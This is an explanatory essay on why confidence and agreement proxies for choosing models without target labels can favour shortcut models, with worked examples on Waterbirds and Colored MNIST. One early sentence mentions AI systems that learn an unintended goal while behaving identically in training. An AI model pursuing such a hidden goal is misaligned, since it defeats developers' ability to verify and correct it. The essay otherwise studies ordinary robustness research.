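# Why confidence and agreement favour models that rely on shortcuts

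## Choosing a model without labels, and what a shortcut is

Label-free model selection means choosing among several trained models when nobody has the correct answers, or labels, for the data the chosen model will be used on. A team doing this has labelled source data, on which it trained and validated the models, and unlabelled target data from the setting where the chosen model will be used. The models may differ in architecture, training method or only the random seed. To pick one, the team often looks at how confident the models are on the target data, or how much they agree with one another.

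Confidence and agreement can both mislead when a model has learned a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the source data but not in the target data. Such a model can be confident and wrong, and other models that learned the same shortcut will tend to agree with it. The problem also arises in AI safety, where developers may need to distinguish a system that learned the intended goal from one that learned a different goal but behaved identically in training.

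### Why people choose without labels

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a practitioner who needs to know how well an X-ray classifier will work at a new hospital. Radiologists could label a sample of the new images, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes fresh labels as prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, especially when the target data keep changing. Unlabelled images are plentiful by comparison.

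Measuring accuracy on held-out source data requires no target labels, and source accuracy is sometimes a good guide to target accuracy. In many collections of models, the two rise together along a nearly straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites other cases where they were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing a model is itself a learning problem and so requires an assumption about how the target data relate to the source data. Choosing the model with the best source accuracy assumes that the source and target data are similar.

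*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, ranks six foundation models, which are large pretrained models that users adapt to their own tasks. It compares each ranking with the true target ordering by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. When source labels were used to build a classifier for the task, the paper's label-free score reached 0.943 in every setting, while source accuracy fell to 0.829 in one of them. These differences are small with only six models. A correlation of 0.943 means that one pair of neighbours swapped places, and 0.829 can result from one model landing two places off.

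### Estimating accuracy and ranking models

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, distinguish between estimating the accuracy of a single fixed model on many unlabelled test sets and ranking many models on a single unlabelled test set.

A method can estimate accuracy badly but still rank models correctly, or the reverse. Suppose two models have true target accuracies of 80% and 70%, and a method estimates them at 95% and 85%. Both estimates are 15 points too high, but the ranking is right. Now suppose the true accuracies are 80% and 78%, and the method estimates them at 78% and 80%. Each estimate is off by only two points, but the ranking is backwards. An error that is the same for every model doesn't change the ranking, but an error that favours one type of model can. A method that overrates shortcut models in particular would make this second kind of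 error.

### The proxies and their formulas

A label-free proxy is a number computed from a model's outputs on unlabelled target data and used in place of the model's accuracy. For each target example i, a classifier assigns a probability pᵢ(j) to every class j and predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability is its confidence, cᵢ.

The last column of the table uses a toy case with two classes and four target images. A model's confidences on the four images are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55. On source data, its accuracy is 0.90, its average confidence is 0.94, and its confidence is above 0.80 on 90% of examples. A second model, from another training run, predicts a different class for one of the four images.

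| Proxy | Formula | Toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean of cᵢ over the target examples | 0.775 |
| Negative entropy | mean over the target examples of Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j) | −0.456 |
| Difference of confidences | source accuracy − (average confidence on source − average confidence on target) | 0.735 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | share of target examples with cᵢ > t, where t is set so that the same share on source data equals source accuracy | 0.50 |
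| Disagreement estimate | share of target examples on which two separately trained models differ, read as their error | 0.25, so accuracy 0.75 |

Negative entropy reaches its maximum of zero when a model puts all its probability on one class. By itself it can only rank models, because it is not on the same scale as accuracy. The other four measures estimate accuracy or error. In the toy case, the accuracies they imply range from 50% to 77.5% for the same model on the same images.

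Average confidence can be used to estimate accuracy because the two are equal for a calibrated model. A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with probability p are right a fraction p of the time, for every p. Guillory and colleagues note that modern neural networks are often miscalibrated, and they propose the difference of confidences to correct for this. The toy model is overconfident by four points on source data, so the formula subtracts four points from its target confidence. The correction is exact only if the model is equally overconfident on source and target data. Garg and colleagues, who introduced ATC, observe that models calibrated on source data seldom stay calibrated on a new target.

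The disagreement estimate needs no probabilities. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture twice on the same data and found that the rate at which the two networks' predictions differed on unlabelled test data estimated their test error.

How well the proxies rank models depends heavily on the data. In tests by Deng and colleagues, ATC had a rank correlation of 0.994 with true accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs made to resemble the standard ImageNet test set. On Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue slides, the correlation was 0.111, so ATC's ranking gave almost no information about which models were more accurate. The correlation for average confidence was 0.709 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.192 on Camelyon17.

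### Waterbirds, landbirds and the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that makes a good running example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

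The bird's appearance is the core feature, because its relation to the label holds in both source and target data. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training images but not reliably elsewhere. In a conflict example, such as a mallard in a bamboo forest, the shortcut predicts the wrong label. A shortcut model relies on the background, while a sound model relies on the bird's appearance.

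Which feature counts as core depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear on every waterbird picture.

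Standard training minimises the average loss on the training data, which does not rule out using the background. According to the survey, models tend to learn whichever feature is easier to learn, and they rely on the shortcut when the core feature is noisier.

To measure the harm from a shortcut, researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. The four groups here are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Their average weights each group by its share of the skewed training set, so the conflict examples barely affect it.

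Some invented numbers make the consequence for model selection plain. Let a background model be right on 98% of ordinary images and 40% of conflict examples, and let a bird model be right on 92% of both. If c is the share of conflict examples, the background model's accuracy is

0.98 × (1 − c) + 0.40 × c.

The background model's accuracy is 95.1% in source data with c = 0.05, about three points higher than the bird model's. In target data it falls to 69% with c = 0.5 and to about 46% with c = 0.9, while the bird model stays at 92%. The bird model is more accurate once conflict examples make up a little over 10% of the target data. Someone who chooses by source accuracy picks the background model however many conflict examples the target data contains.

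### Correlation shift and other changes in the data

A correlation shift is a change between source and target in how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. The term comes from *OoD-Bench* (2021), which distinguished two dimensions of change, diversity shift and correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines a diversity shift as one that brings in inputs from a region unseen in training while the process that generates the data stays the same, and a correlation shift as one that alters or reverses spurious correlations present in training. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of computer-generated dog images, uses a stricter version in which the correlation between a breed and its background is positive in training and negative at test.

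Success on corrupted images is weak evidence about how a method will perform under correlation shift. ImageNet-C, a common test of image corruption, applies 19 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Blurring every bird photograph doesn't change how many waterbirds appear on water, but it does remove evidence, so a model's confidence can be expected to fall along with its accuracy. For one vision transformer on ImageNet-C, Deng and colleagues found that ATC accounted for 97.7% of the variance in accuracy across corruptions, though for another network, ConvNeXt, it accounted for only 41%. When the image is a sharp picture of a mallard in a bamboo forest, a model that relies on the background still has all the evidence it uses, so its confidence may stay high even when it is wrong.

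Class frequencies can change too, which is called label shift. A wildlife camera on a lake might record nine waterbirds for every landbird, with each kind on its usual background as often as before. Label shift can make proxies unreliable for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested a proxy that rewards a model for spreading its predictions over many classes. When the target set contained every type of blood cell equally often, the proxy appeared to pick the best of 15 models. With realistic frequencies, its choice scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best model in macro-F1, an accuracy-like score from 0 to 1 that weights all classes equally, and selecting by source accuracy gave a better model. The proxy penalised models for predicting rare cell types rarely, as a good model should.

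### Datasets with known shortcuts

Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from six datasets. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes five of them, and the sixth, Colored MNIST, comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Conflict group and its share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
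| Colored MNIST | Tell digits 0–4 from 5–9 | Red or green colour | Digits whose colour points to the wrong label; 10% and 20% in the two training sets, 90% in the target |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Waterbirds on land, 1.2% (also landbirds on water) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men, 0.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a Christian identity, which goes with non-toxic | Toxic comments with such a mention, 0.9% |
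| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words, which go with contradiction | Entailed sentences with negation, 0.7% (also neutral ones) |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray | A support device such as a chest drain | Patients with fluid and no device, 4.9% |

The harm to patients is most obvious in the CheXpert case. Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain, and Jones and colleagues point out that these may be the patients who haven't yet received a diagnosis or treatment.

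Colored MNIST is the most extreme case. A quarter of its labels were flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, while colour, the shortcut, predicts it 80% or 90% of the time in training. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the target, far below guessing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish Colored MNIST from the other datasets in their benchmark suite because a new environment changes the relation between image and label, whereas in the others it mostly changes how the images look.

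Newer training runs still show a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard training gives average and worst-group accuracies of 95.0% and 57.6% on CelebA, 85.4% and 63.2% on CivilComments, and 81.0% and 66.4% on MultiNLI.

Lynch and colleagues object that Colored MNIST is too simple to reflect real shortcuts, and that a training method with access to group labels already reaches 90.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. This is a fair objection to using these datasets to challenge training methods. For studying selection, though, their easiness is almost an advantage, because a test of selection needs a pool with both sound models and shortcut models, and we have to know which are which.

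Suppose the pool contains only the bird model and the background model. On a target where half the photographs are conflict examples, the bird model is right 92% of the time and the background model 69%. If the background model's average confidence there is 0.95 and the bird model's is 0.90, a team that selects by confidence will choose the background model and lose 23 percentage points of accuracy without any sign of a problem. Whether real models behave like this, and when a proxy ranks a shortcut model above a sound one, are empirical questions, and the answers may differ from one proxy to the next.

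## Why a model's outputs alone may not reveal a shortcut

Garg and colleagues proved that no proxy can, in general, determine a model's target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however plentiful. Their result covers every kind of shift, while a second argument applies to shortcut models in particular. If a model relies only on the shortcut, its outputs can look the same on source and target data even when its accuracy falls sharply on the target data.

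### What source data and target inputs can determine

Suppose a team has unlimited data and knows the source distribution p_s(x, y), which gives how often each input x occurs with each label y. It also knows p_t(x), which gives how often each input occurs in the target data, but not p_t(y | x), the probability of each label given a target input. Garg and colleagues showed that this knowledge determines the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only when it also determines p_t(y | x).

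One direction of the proof is easy. If only one set of label probabilities fits what the team knows, the team can use those probabilities to calculate how often any classifier is wrong.

For the other direction, suppose two different sets of label probabilities, A and B, both fit everything the team has observed. With labels 0 and 1, a classifier can predict 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under A than under B, and 1 wherever it is less likely. At each of these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under A than under B. The gap between its two error rates is the average of |p_A(1 | x) − p_B(1 | x)| over the target inputs, which is above zero because A and B differ. Since the observations don't favour A or B, the team has no way to tell which error rate is the true one.

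The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit A and B, so it doesn't rule out estimating the accuracy of one particular model. That model might have the same error rate under A and B, but the team would need a reason beyond its data to believe this.

Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green digits, provides an example. In the source data, the digit's shape matches the label on 75% of images and its colour on 85%. Suppose that in the unlabelled target images, shape and colour indicate the same label only 30% of the time. This could happen in more than one way. For example, shape could still match the label 75% of the time while colour matches it only 10% of the time, or colour could still match it 85% of the time while shape matches it only about 21% of the time. If the labels are balanced and the two cues err independently, both cases produce exactly the same collection of images. A model that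 follows shape scores 75% in the first case and 21% in the second, while a model that follows colour scores 10% and 85%. The unlabelled images therefore can't show which model is better. Anyone who knows the dataset will dismiss the second case because the task is to read the digit, but the images don't contain that information.

### Covariate shift and label shift

An assumption about the shift can determine p_t(y | x), the label probabilities for a given target input. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the label probabilities for a given input stay the same. This determines p_t(y | x) if the source data cover the target inputs. Under label shift, only the class frequencies change, which determines p_t(y | x) if the classes look different enough from each other. The team can then estimate accuracy by reweighting its labelled source examples, using p_t(x)/p_s(x)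 under covariate shift and p_t(y)/p_s(y) under label shift.

Garg and colleagues used two overlapping bell curves to show that these assumptions can give different errors for the same classifier and the same data. In an invented version with birds, a classifier calls a bird a waterbird whenever a detector reports webbed feet. Half the birds in the source data are waterbirds, and the detector reports webbed feet on 60% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds, so the classifier's error is 30%. At a new wildlife camera, the detector reports webbed feet in 56% of photographs, up from 40% in the source data.

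If this is label shift, waterbirds must now make up 90% of the birds, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The classifier misses 40% of the waterbirds and misreads 20% of the landbirds, so its error is

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 38%.

If it is covariate shift, the source probabilities still hold for each detector result. In the source data, a quarter of the birds with reported webbed feet were landbirds, and a third of those without were waterbirds. The error is

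0.56 × 1/4 + 0.44 × 1/3 ≈ 29%.

The same evidence implies that the error has risen by eight points or fallen by about one, depending on the assumption.

Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong and follows from a sign error in the last line of their derivation. If the detector reported webbed feet on 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds, for example, the error would be 20% under both assumptions. Their corollary, that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, still holds because it only needs the errors to differ for some classifiers. A method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong for some classifiers under label shift. Every estimator, including ATC, therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not.

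The original Colored MNIST shift is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, because reversing the relation between colour and label changes both the label probabilities for a given image and the appearance of each class. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant with the same change in correlation that is a covariate shift, because the correlation comes from selecting which combinations of digit and colour enter the dataset. Two datasets can therefore have the same correlation shift, even though reweighting the images would recover the target accuracy in only one of them.

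Collecting more unlabelled data won't settle which assumption is right. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives a formula for a model's target error under covariate shift and acknowledges that observable data can't directly test the assumption. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a similar limit for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels rather than one. They constructed two target distributions that a team can't tell apart without target labels but that need different cut-offs for including a label. Any rule that doesn't use target labels behaves identically under both. If it includes enough labels to be reliable under one distribution, its sets are needlessly large under the other.

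People who build estimators accept that a model's outputs alone may not reveal a shortcut. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present a tool that adjusts a model's confidence on labelled source data and then applies the same adjustment to the target. They assume, but do not guarantee, that the adjustment carries over. The tool is for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and they ask users to make sure that labels keep their meaning and that patient populations are similar. Where the relation between confidence and correctness may have fundamentally changed, they recommend labelling a small target sample. A correlation shift can change that relation even if the scanner stays the same, for example if a hospital starts inserting chest drains later in treatment.

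### A model that reads only the shortcut

The argument about shortcut models has three premises:

1. The model reads only the shortcut. On Waterbirds, its output would depend on the background and on nothing else in the photograph.
2. The shortcut is distributed in the target data as it was in the source data. Water makes up the same share of backgrounds, whichever birds appear on it.
3. The estimator uses only the model's outputs on the target data, together with the labelled source data.

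The first two premises imply that the model's outputs have the same distribution on source and target data. The estimator therefore returns the same number on target data as it would on a fresh batch of source data. If the estimator is accurate on source data, that number is the model's source accuracy. ATC and the difference of confidences equal source accuracy by construction, and average confidence equals it if the model is calibrated on source data.

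The true target accuracy could be 90% or 10%, depending on which birds appear on which backgrounds, and the estimate would be the same. Replacing confidence with entropy doesn't help, because both are computed from the same outputs. Subtracting a safety margin doesn't help much either, because the estimate would then be too low on source data and still the same for every target.

In the covariate-shift variant of Colored MNIST, a team could recover a colour-only model's target accuracy by reweighting the images, so the obstacle in the impossibility result does not arise. But if red and green stay equally common, the model's outputs alone contain no sign of the shift.

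Each premise can fail, and the first is probably too strong for most trained networks. A model that followed only the background would misclassify every waterbird on land, yet standard training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 60%, so the trained models must also have used the bird. Networks trained on Colored MNIST come closer to using only the shortcut. A model that always follows colour scores 10% in the target, and the standard network in *Invariant Risk Minimization* scored 17.1%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried nine training methods with 20 settings each. When they chose among the settings by source accuracy, every method scored between 10.0% and 10.5% in the target. When they chose with target labels instead, standard training reached 30.0% and the best method 65.2%, so training had produced better models that were not chosen by source accuracy. Even a score of 10% doesn't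 prove that a network ignores shape, because colour could decide every prediction while shape affects only the confidence.

The second premise fails whenever the shortcut becomes more or less common, but the model's outputs may change only a little. In the Waterbirds training images, about 26% of backgrounds are water. A calibrated model that used only the background would be about 98% confident on land and 85% confident on water, for an average of 95%. If each kind of bird appears on water half the time in the target data, the model's average confidence falls to about 92%, while its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

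The frequencies of the predicted labels give a somewhat better warning here. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) use the mismatch between predicted and true label frequencies to set a lower bound on the error. The background-only model now labels half the birds as waterbirds. If waterbirds still make up about 23% of the birds, as in training, at least 27% of its predictions must be wrong. The true error is 50%, so the bound is low but informative. Calculating it requires an assumption about how often each label occurs in the target, and Lu and colleagues assume that the frequencies are close to those in the source. They also note that the bound can be far below the true error when the mismatch is small. If both labels and both colours are equally common, as in the version of Colored MNIST worked through below, the bound for a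 colour-only model is zero even when 90% of its predictions are wrong.

The third premise need not hold, because a team can do more than look at the model's outputs. It can examine the inputs, alter them, or pay for a few target labels, and any of these may expose the shortcut.

### A worked example on Colored MNIST

The original design reduces to two cues, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, and colour matches it 85% of the time in an equal mix of the two training sets. The share of target images on which colour matches the label is q, which is 0.1 in the original target.

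A shape-only model and a colour-only model are both calibrated on the source data. The shape-only model is 75% confident on every image and 75% accurate at every q. The colour-only model is 85% confident on every image, and its target accuracy is q. Both models satisfy the first premise, and they also satisfy the second as long as the labels stay balanced. Average confidence, the difference of confidences and ATC therefore estimate the shape-only model's accuracy at 75%, which is correct, and the colour-only model's at 85%, which is correct only when q is 0.85.

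The third model combines both cues in the way that best predicts the source labels. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, calculated its outputs. When shape and colour agree, its confidence is

(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 94.4%.

When they conflict, it still follows colour, because colour was the more reliable cue in the source data, and its confidence is

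(0.25 × 0.85) / (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15) ≈ 65.4%.

The combined model makes the same predictions as the colour-only model, so its accuracy is also q. Only its confidence depends on shape.

The two cues agree on a share 0.25 + 0.5q of the target images. Weighting the two confidence levels by how often they occur gives an average confidence of about 0.726 + 0.145q. For ATC, 85% of the source images must pass the threshold. The cues agree on only 67.5% of those images, so about 54% of the conflict images must also pass. The conflict images all have the same confidence, so the calculation chooses at random which ones pass. This gives an ATC estimate of about 0.654 + 0.231q. A real network's confidences would vary more smoothly, and the exact figures would change.

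| q | True accuracy, colour-only and combined models | Estimate for colour-only model | Average confidence, combined model | ATC, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (source) | 85% | 85% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 85% | 82.8% | 81.5% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 85% | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 85% | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 85% | 74.1% | 67.7% |

A model's confidence gives some sign of a shortcut if the model relies on it partly, but none if it relies on it fully. The combined model's confidence falls with q because shape and colour conflict more often, in 70% of images at q = 0.1 compared with 32.5% in the source. But confidence falls much less than accuracy does. When q drops by 0.1, the model loses ten points of accuracy, while average confidence drops by about 1.5 points and ATC by 2.3. At q = 0.1, the combined model is right on only a quarter of the images where it is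 94.4% confident. Kamath and colleagues calculate that its squared-error loss at that q is 0.985, nearly twice the 0.5 it would get by always predicting zero, the midpoint between the two labels.

Whether these estimates lead to a bad choice depends on the other models in the pool. The shape-only model is better than the combined model whenever q is below 0.75, but average confidence ranks the combined model higher whenever q is above about 0.16. Average confidence therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order when q is between about 0.16 and 0.75, and ATC does so when q is between about 0.42 and 0.75.

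The accuracy estimates are least accurate where they rank the models correctly. At q = 0.1, average confidence overestimates the combined model's accuracy by 64 points and ATC overestimates it by 58, yet both correctly rank it below the shape-only model. At q = 0.7, average confidence is 13 points too high and ATC less than 12, but both rank the worse model first. A team that judged these proxies by the size of their errors would trust them most in the mild shifts, where they pick the wrong model.

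If the colour-only model is also in the pool, selecting by the proxies picks it in every target where q is below 0.85. At q = 0.1, it is 65 points less accurate than the shape-only model. Selecting by source accuracy does no better, because the colour-only and combined models both score 85% on the source, while the shape-only model scores 75%.

A model's confidence can also fall while its predictions stay just as accurate. Kamath and colleagues consider a second design, in which shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour matches it 77.5% of the time in the pooled source data. The best source predictor follows shape on every image, so it is 90% accurate whatever happens to colour. Its confidence still depends on colour, and is 96.9% when the cues agree and 72.3% when they conflict. If colour reverses so that it matches only 10% of the labels, this model's average confidence drops to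 76.7%, while a colour-only model's stays at 77.5%. Average confidence would then favour the colour-only model, which is right 10% of the time, over the model that is right 90% of the time, though source accuracy would have ranked them correctly.

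## Why shortcut models can be most confident where they are wrong

In Colored MNIST, a model gains accuracy by using colour because the digit's shape doesn't fully determine the label. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, so a model doesn't need the water or land background to predict it. Standard training still produces models that rely partly on that background.

Shortcut models are usually less confident on conflict examples than on ordinary ones. But among conflict examples, their most confident predictions can be the most likely to be wrong.

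### Why training uses a shortcut it doesn't need

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks. The core feature x_c fully determines the label and has the same distribution in source and target data. The shortcut x_s is either +1 or −1, and within each class it is independent of the core feature. The classifier computes a score

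h(x) = w_c · x_c + w_s x_s + constant

and predicts the label y = +1 if the score is positive and y = −1 if it is negative. The margin, y · h(x), is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. Its size reflects how far the example lies from the decision boundary.

In the simplest of these tasks, the core feature also takes only the values +1 and −1, so the data consist of four points. Garg and colleagues used the same kind of toy model in their theorem about ATC. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. On these four points it puts no weight on the shortcut, even if the shortcut matches 99% of the labels. A strong correlation therefore doesn't fully explain why models use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two further causes, a geometric skew and a statistical skew.

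The geometric skew arises because fitting more real images takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this for linear classifiers on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and they suspect the reason is that larger samples contain more hard cases. Conflict examples are rare, so a classifier can fit them with much smaller core weights than it would need for the whole training set. The classifier with the smallest total weight therefore uses the shortcut for the ordinary examples and small core weights for the conflict examples.

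Let r be the size of the core weights needed to fit only the conflict examples, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. The theorem states that the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. The lower bound is of little use for moderate skews, because it is above zero only when r is below 0.25. As the correlation disappears, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the shortcut's weight towards zero.

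Suppose the shortcut's weight is 0.8 and a photograph of a duck on a lake has a margin of 1, with the bird contributing 0.2 and the background 0.8. If the same duck appears in a forest, the margin becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With a shortcut weight close to 1, the margin would go from about 1 to about −1, and the model would be as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. This problem does not show up in training, because the maximum-margin classifier still gets every training conflict example right. Its core weights fit those particular photographs and may not help much with new ones.

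The statistical skew comes from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which changes the weights in small steps. At the start, every example affects the weights about equally, so the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of training examples in which the shortcut matches the label. Later steps could correct this, but each example affects the weights less as the model fits it better.

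The four-point task has an exact solution if the loss on each example is e^(−y·h(x)) and the weights start at zero. After training time t, the margin is ln(1 + 2pt) on ordinary examples and ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) on conflict examples. With p = 0.95, the shortcut's weight is 37% of the core weight at t = 100, 18% at t = 10,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000. This ratio falls because the shortcut's weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the same slow decline, in proportion to 1/ln t, holds for all their easy tasks when there is no geometric skew, and that it is slower when the correlation is stronger.

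They also tested the statistical skew on neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one where the shortcut matched the label and one where it opposed it, and then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't affect how hard they are to separate, so any change must come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the shortcut than those trained on the balanced data.

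On the easy tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the shortcut when the training data has neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways too.

### Accuracy above a confidence threshold

Average confidence and ATC both treat confident predictions as more likely to be right. Jones and colleagues examined whether this holds within each group of examples. They studied selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. For two classes, they measured confidence as

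c = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability the model gives to its predicted label. This confidence is 0 at a probability of 50%, 1 at 88% and 2 at 98%. Their margin is c for a correct prediction and −c for a wrong one. At threshold τ, the model is right on examples with margins of τ or more, wrong on those with margins of −τ or less, and silent on the rest. If F(m) is the share of examples with a margin of at most m, accuracy on the answered examples is

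A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

To see how this works with a shortcut, suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that the background matches the bird in 95% of source photographs. The evidence from the bird follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, where positive values favour the correct label. The background contributes 1.47 towards the correct label on ordinary photographs and 1.47 towards the wrong label on conflict examples. The shortcut's weight settled at this value in the four-point task, and here it makes the model perfectly calibrated on source data. The mean margin is therefore 2.47 on ordinary photographs and −0.47 on conflict examples.

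| Lowest probability at which the model answers | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, conflict | Accuracy, source (5% conflict) | Accuracy, target (50% conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (always answers) | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| 88% | over 99.9% | 19.1% | 98.3% | 77.0% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 9.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |

A stricter threshold makes the model look better on both the source and target data, but its accuracy on conflict examples falls from 32% to 10%. When a conflict example has strong evidence from the bird, that evidence nearly cancels out the evidence from the background, so the example ends up near the decision boundary. When the evidence from the bird is weak or misleading, the example ends up far on the wrong side, so the model is most confident on these conflict examples.

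A shortcut model can be perfectly calibrated on source data and still be most confident where it is wrong. Calibration guarantees that more confident predictions are more accurate over the source data as a whole, but not within each group.

Jones and colleagues proved that, for some margin distributions, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if it starts at one half or above, and never rises if it starts below one half. The result applies to distributions that are symmetric about their mean and left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of F curves downwards at every point below the mean. Normal and uniform distributions have both properties, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, even if it has two separate peaks.

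A small increase in the threshold τ removes the remaining wrong answers at a rate of f(−τ)/F(−τ) and the remaining right ones at a rate of f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)), where f is the density of the margins. Accuracy rises if the first rate is larger. When the mean margin is positive, the wrong answers lie further out in a tail of the distribution than the right answers. The part further out thins faster because of left-log-concavity, so the threshold removes wrong answers at a higher rate. When the mean is negative, as on the conflict examples above, the right answers lie further out and are removed faster.

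A second result extends this to some skewed distributions. If accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it still rises after the distribution is skewed to the right. If accuracy falls with the threshold, it still falls after the distribution is skewed to the left. Neither result covers a group whose accuracy starts above one half but which has a long tail of confident errors.

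Ranking the models by average confidence can also put them in the wrong order, as in the Colored MNIST example. On a target where half the photographs are conflict examples, the invented model has an average confidence of about 88% but an accuracy of 66%. A model that used only the bird would have 84% for both.

### What happens on real datasets

Jones and colleagues trained standard networks on five datasets with known shortcuts and gradually raised the threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the effect on accuracy in the worst group differed between datasets.

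On CelebA, where models tell blond hair from other hair, worst-group accuracy fell as the threshold rose, as the theorem predicts when accuracy starts below one half. Results were mixed on Waterbirds, CivilComments and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert-device. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell. These groups started above one half, but their margins had a longer tail on the wrong side, so the theorems don't predict which way accuracy should move.

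On MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell how two sentences relate, answering only when confident improved accuracy in the worst group, but improved it more in other groups. When the confidence threshold was strict enough that the model answered only half of all examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

To find out whether the threshold treated groups evenly, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than the hypothetical ones. Jones and colleagues proved that this must happen at every threshold if the two margin distributions are log-concave and differ only in position. The margins on CheXpert-device nearly fit this pattern.

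Jones and colleagues found similar trends with another measure of confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much its output varies. The drop in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was more pronounced with this measure.

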